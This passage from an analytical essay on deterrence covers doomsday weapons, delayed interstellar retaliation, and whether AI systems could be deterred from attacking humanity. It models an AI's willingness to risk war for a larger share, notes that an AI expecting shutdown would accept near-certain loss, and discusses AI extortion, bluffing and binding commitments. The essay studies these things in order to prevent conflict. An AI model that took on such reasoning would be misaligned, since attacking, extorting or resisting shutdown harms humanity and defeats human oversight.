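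Truly reckless parties are harder to deter. In the earlier calculation with shares, a 30% chance that a retaliatory exchange would end civilization lowered the threshold for $q$ from 94% to 50%. If B ignores that danger, the threshold is still 94%.

The extreme case is a weapon that destroys everything, as vacuum decay would if it is possible. Nobody would survive to retaliate, so $q$ is zero. Retaliation also couldn't add to the attacker's loss, because the attacker would already be dead. Only the owner's wish to go on existing would prevent the weapon's use. An owner without that wish could be stopped only by denial, which the commenter who raised vacuum decay under Carlsmith's talk suggests would take policing everywhere. If 1,000 groups could build the weapon and each had a one in 10,000 chance of using it in any given year, the world would have an almost 10% chance of ending each year.

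A group might also hope to gain from such a weapon without using it, as in Christiano's example of a 1% group that demands an even split. If the group really will destroy the world when the others refuse, it risks its 1% share for a chance at 50%, so the threat is worthwhile if the others are more than 2% likely to give in. For a group that already holds 40%, that likelihood would have to be more than 80%. The smallest groups therefore have the strongest motive to make doomsday threats and the least to lose from any punishment. Giving in is a poor policy for the majority, since two successful demands of this size would leave it with nothing.

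### Retaliation that arrives decades late

Between star systems, punishment might come long after the attack. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, examined whether extraterrestrials might destroy humanity as a precaution. He notes that his reasoning also applies to two systems inhabited by the same species, such as a home world and its colony. Any ship fast enough to travel between stars is a weapon of mass destruction. The energies in the table are Korhonen's, in billions of tons of TNT. The warning times are for a ship detected one light-hour away, a little beyond the orbit of Jupiter, and account for the hour its light takes to arrive.

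| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Impact energy of one metric ton (billions of tons of TNT) | Warning if the defender sees it one light-hour away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 hours |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1 hour |
| 0.75 | 11 | 20 minutes |
| 0.99 | 131 | 36 seconds |

Korhonen puts the world's nuclear arsenal at about 6.5 billion tons of TNT. At the highest speed, a projectile of one metric ton would carry nearly as much energy as humanity now uses in a year, so only a very rich civilization could launch many of them.

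These short warning times are easy to overlook. *Space-Warfare-Analysis*, an unsigned web page, allows a defender's laser about 4,000 seconds to push aside a projectile that approaches at 0.9 times the speed of light from one light-hour away. But the defender can't see the projectile for the first 3,600 of those seconds, which leaves only 400. To have 4,000 seconds after the first sighting, the defender would have to spot it from ten light-hours away. *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* notes that defenders within one solar system would see an approaching fleet days or months ahead, which removes the advantage of striking first, except perhaps with weapons near the speed of light.

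Conquest is much harder than destruction across the distances between galaxies. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an essay on intergalactic war, which explains that invasion ships must carry fuel to slow down on arrival, and the attacker has to accelerate that fuel too. A projectile needs no braking fuel. The difficulty of invasion would discourage an attacker who wanted the other galaxy's resources, but an attacker who wants a larger share of the total can get it just by destroying those resources.

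Delay weakens deterrence. If two systems are ten light-years apart and fire projectiles at half the speed of light, an attack lands after 20 years, and retaliation lands at least 20 years after that. An attacker who discounts the future by 3% a year counts a loss that comes 20 years after the gain at 55% of its value. If $G$ and $L$ are otherwise equal, the threshold for $q$ rises from 50% to 64%. At 100 light-years, the threshold is 99.7%, so retaliation hardly matters.

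The argument about shares concerns the long-run future, so the attackers who matter most to it are patient and don't discount later losses. But delay also gives an attacker time to spread out. If the attacker and the victim both double their holdings every ten years by settling other systems, a first strike that destroys the victim's home in year 20 destroys a quarter of the victim's holdings. A reply that destroys only the attacker's home in year 40 destroys about 6% of the attacker's. A retaliatory force would therefore need to reach many systems.

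Korhonen argues that the long distances between civilizations help deterrence in several ways. Nobody needs forces on high alert, so the risk of an accidental launch nearly disappears. Retaliation can't poison the retaliator's own planet, which makes the threat more credible. The survivors also have years to work out who attacked them. He concludes that a preventive attack is a flawed strategy, because the attacker could never be sure of success, and that even irrationally aggressive civilizations can probably be deterred.

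Korhonen considers an attacker so advanced that retaliation can't harm it. He argues that such a civilization would have little need to destroy its neighbors, since it has nothing to fear from them, space holds ample resources, and trade would benefit both sides. This argument is plausible for a civilization that wants safety but fails for one that wants a larger share, because even a harmless neighbor owns a star system. Korhonen's conclusion therefore applies to attackers seeking a larger share only if their technology is close enough to the defender's for retaliation to do damage.

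### What a far-sighted AI would have to lose

Caring about the distant future would not by itself make AI systems easier to deter than people. An AI that cares about the next billion years has far more to lose from defeat than a politician who cares about the next election, but it also has far more to gain from victory. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $G$ to $L$, so the size of the future cancels out.

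An AI's present share and how strongly it wants more both matter. In the table, an attacker ends up with either everything or nothing.

| Attacker | Highest chance of losing everything that it would accept |
|---|---|
| AI with 1%, to which each extra point is worth the same | 99% |
| AI with 50%, to which each extra point is worth the same | 50% |
| AI with 50%, which values the square root of its share | 29% |
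| AI with 90%, to which each extra point is worth the same | 10% |
| The democracy in the earlier example | 5% |

An AI that owns nothing and expects its makers to shut it down resembles the case in the first row. An AI with a secure claim to something, or with goals that a modest share would nearly satisfy, is much easier to deter.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that under present law, humans and human-level AIs with conflicting goals would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. For example, each side might get a payoff of 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim gets 0. The paper proposes letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Humans and AIs could then begin with small trades that benefit both, and repeat them.

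Repetition normally helps because a cheated partner can stop trading. It can't help if the first attack permanently disables the victim, which is the danger *AI Rights for Human Safety* describes. Trade then has to make peace more valuable than victory, which in this example means adding more than 1 to the peaceful payoff. A threat of retaliation that would cut a lone attacker's payoff from 4 to 1 deters attack without any trade if $q$ exceeds one third. Combining trade with retaliation reduces how much of each is needed.

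Carlsmith argues that trade may not be enough, because he expects human labor to be wildly uncompetitive once AI can do almost everything. Comparative advantage implies that even a very productive party can gain by trading with a less productive one, but the gain from trading with humans may be smaller than the value of the land and energy that keep them alive.

### Whether better calculation would prevent war

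An AI might judge risks more accurately than people do, which should prevent wars caused by overconfidence. Goldstein tests this idea with a standard bargaining model. Two sides divide a pot of resources, war destroys a fraction of it, and the winner takes what is left. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, each expects 40% of the pot from war, so both prefer any split between 40/60 and 60/40 to fighting. But if each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 52%, and no split can give both that much.

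A more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. If war would destroy over half of what two sides are fighting over, both would do better to split it evenly, even if each were certain of victory. Retaliation makes war more destructive, so this is a strong point in its favor. But the point doesn't apply to groups that care only about their share of influence. For them, even slight overconfidence on both sides can rule out a deal.

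Goldstein thinks overconfidence is especially likely between humans and AIs. Nobody knows how to turn scores on AI tests into a chance of military victory, the two sides have never fought, and they may reason differently from the same facts. Many people may never accept that an AI could be a serious opponent, and would act as if their own chance of winning were 100%. An AI that calculated the odds correctly would struggle to convince them otherwise, particularly since it would have an incentive to bluff. An accurate estimate helps the side that has it avoid foolish attacks, but peace requires the two sides' estimates to be compatible.

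Even perfect information may not prevent war if one side is growing stronger. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of winning a war today and will have an 80% chance in ten years, and that war at either time would destroy 20% of what is at stake. Humanity can expect 64% of the original total from fighting now, but in ten years the AI would need to offer it only 16%. Humans would have reason to attack early unless the AI could credibly promise to keep giving them at least 64% once it no longer had to.

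Goldstein restricts his analysis to AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. He excludes much stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing in a conflict, like a person stepping on an anthill. The threat of retaliation would do little to deter such a system, however well it calculates, because $L$ is close to zero.

### Promises that others can check

AI systems might be better than governments at making credible promises. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, each of two AI systems can bind itself in a way the other can verify, for example by handing its remaining decisions to a successor or adopting a fixed decision rule. It can also make a partial commitment early and settle the details after learning more. Each system may open or close a channel, such as a server both trust, through which it finds out whether the other has made a credible commitment.

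If this worked, it would remove the doubt about $w$, because a victim that had verifiably bound itself to retaliate would do so without needing a taste for revenge or a sealed letter. But the same ability would make extortion more credible. The first system to bind itself to an unreasonable demand could leave the other to choose between yielding and war. This may be one reason to close the channel, since a threat can't influence a system that never hears it. But with the channel closed, both systems could lock in incompatible demands before hearing from each other. If each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, both will do so 4% of the time.

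Promises are hardest to believe when they come from a party about to become overwhelmingly powerful. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. A public promise works because a government loses something by breaking it. If an aggressive government would lose 5 points of influence by breaking its promise but gain 45 by exploiting its advantage, it can promise restraint, wait and then attack. Even a sincere government might change its aims once it had the power, or lose office to one with different aims.

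An AI has one advantage over a government in this respect, because a copy restored years later starts with the same aims it had when it was saved. But its developers can retrain it, and Goldstein notes that AI systems often behave unpredictably in situations unlike those they were trained on. Holding overwhelming power would be such a situation. Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make it difficult or impossible to harm the others afterwards. These are more reliable than promises because they don't depend on what anyone later wants, but they require the stronger party to give up something of value while it still has the choice.

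They are more hopeful when rivals are unsure about the danger. A rival may doubt that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, and that it would use that advantage to destroy other states. If the rival gives each a 50% chance, the chance of disaster is 12.5%. Reassurance that lowered the third probability to 20% would cut the total to 5%, which might make a preventive war seem not worth the risk.

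An AI's promise can reassure others only if they can check it, though, and researchers have little insight into how current systems pursue their goals. Two AI systems of similar design might learn to inspect each other before people learn to inspect either. Another AI could then deter an AI more easily than a human government could, because the government would have to guess whether the AI meant what it promised.
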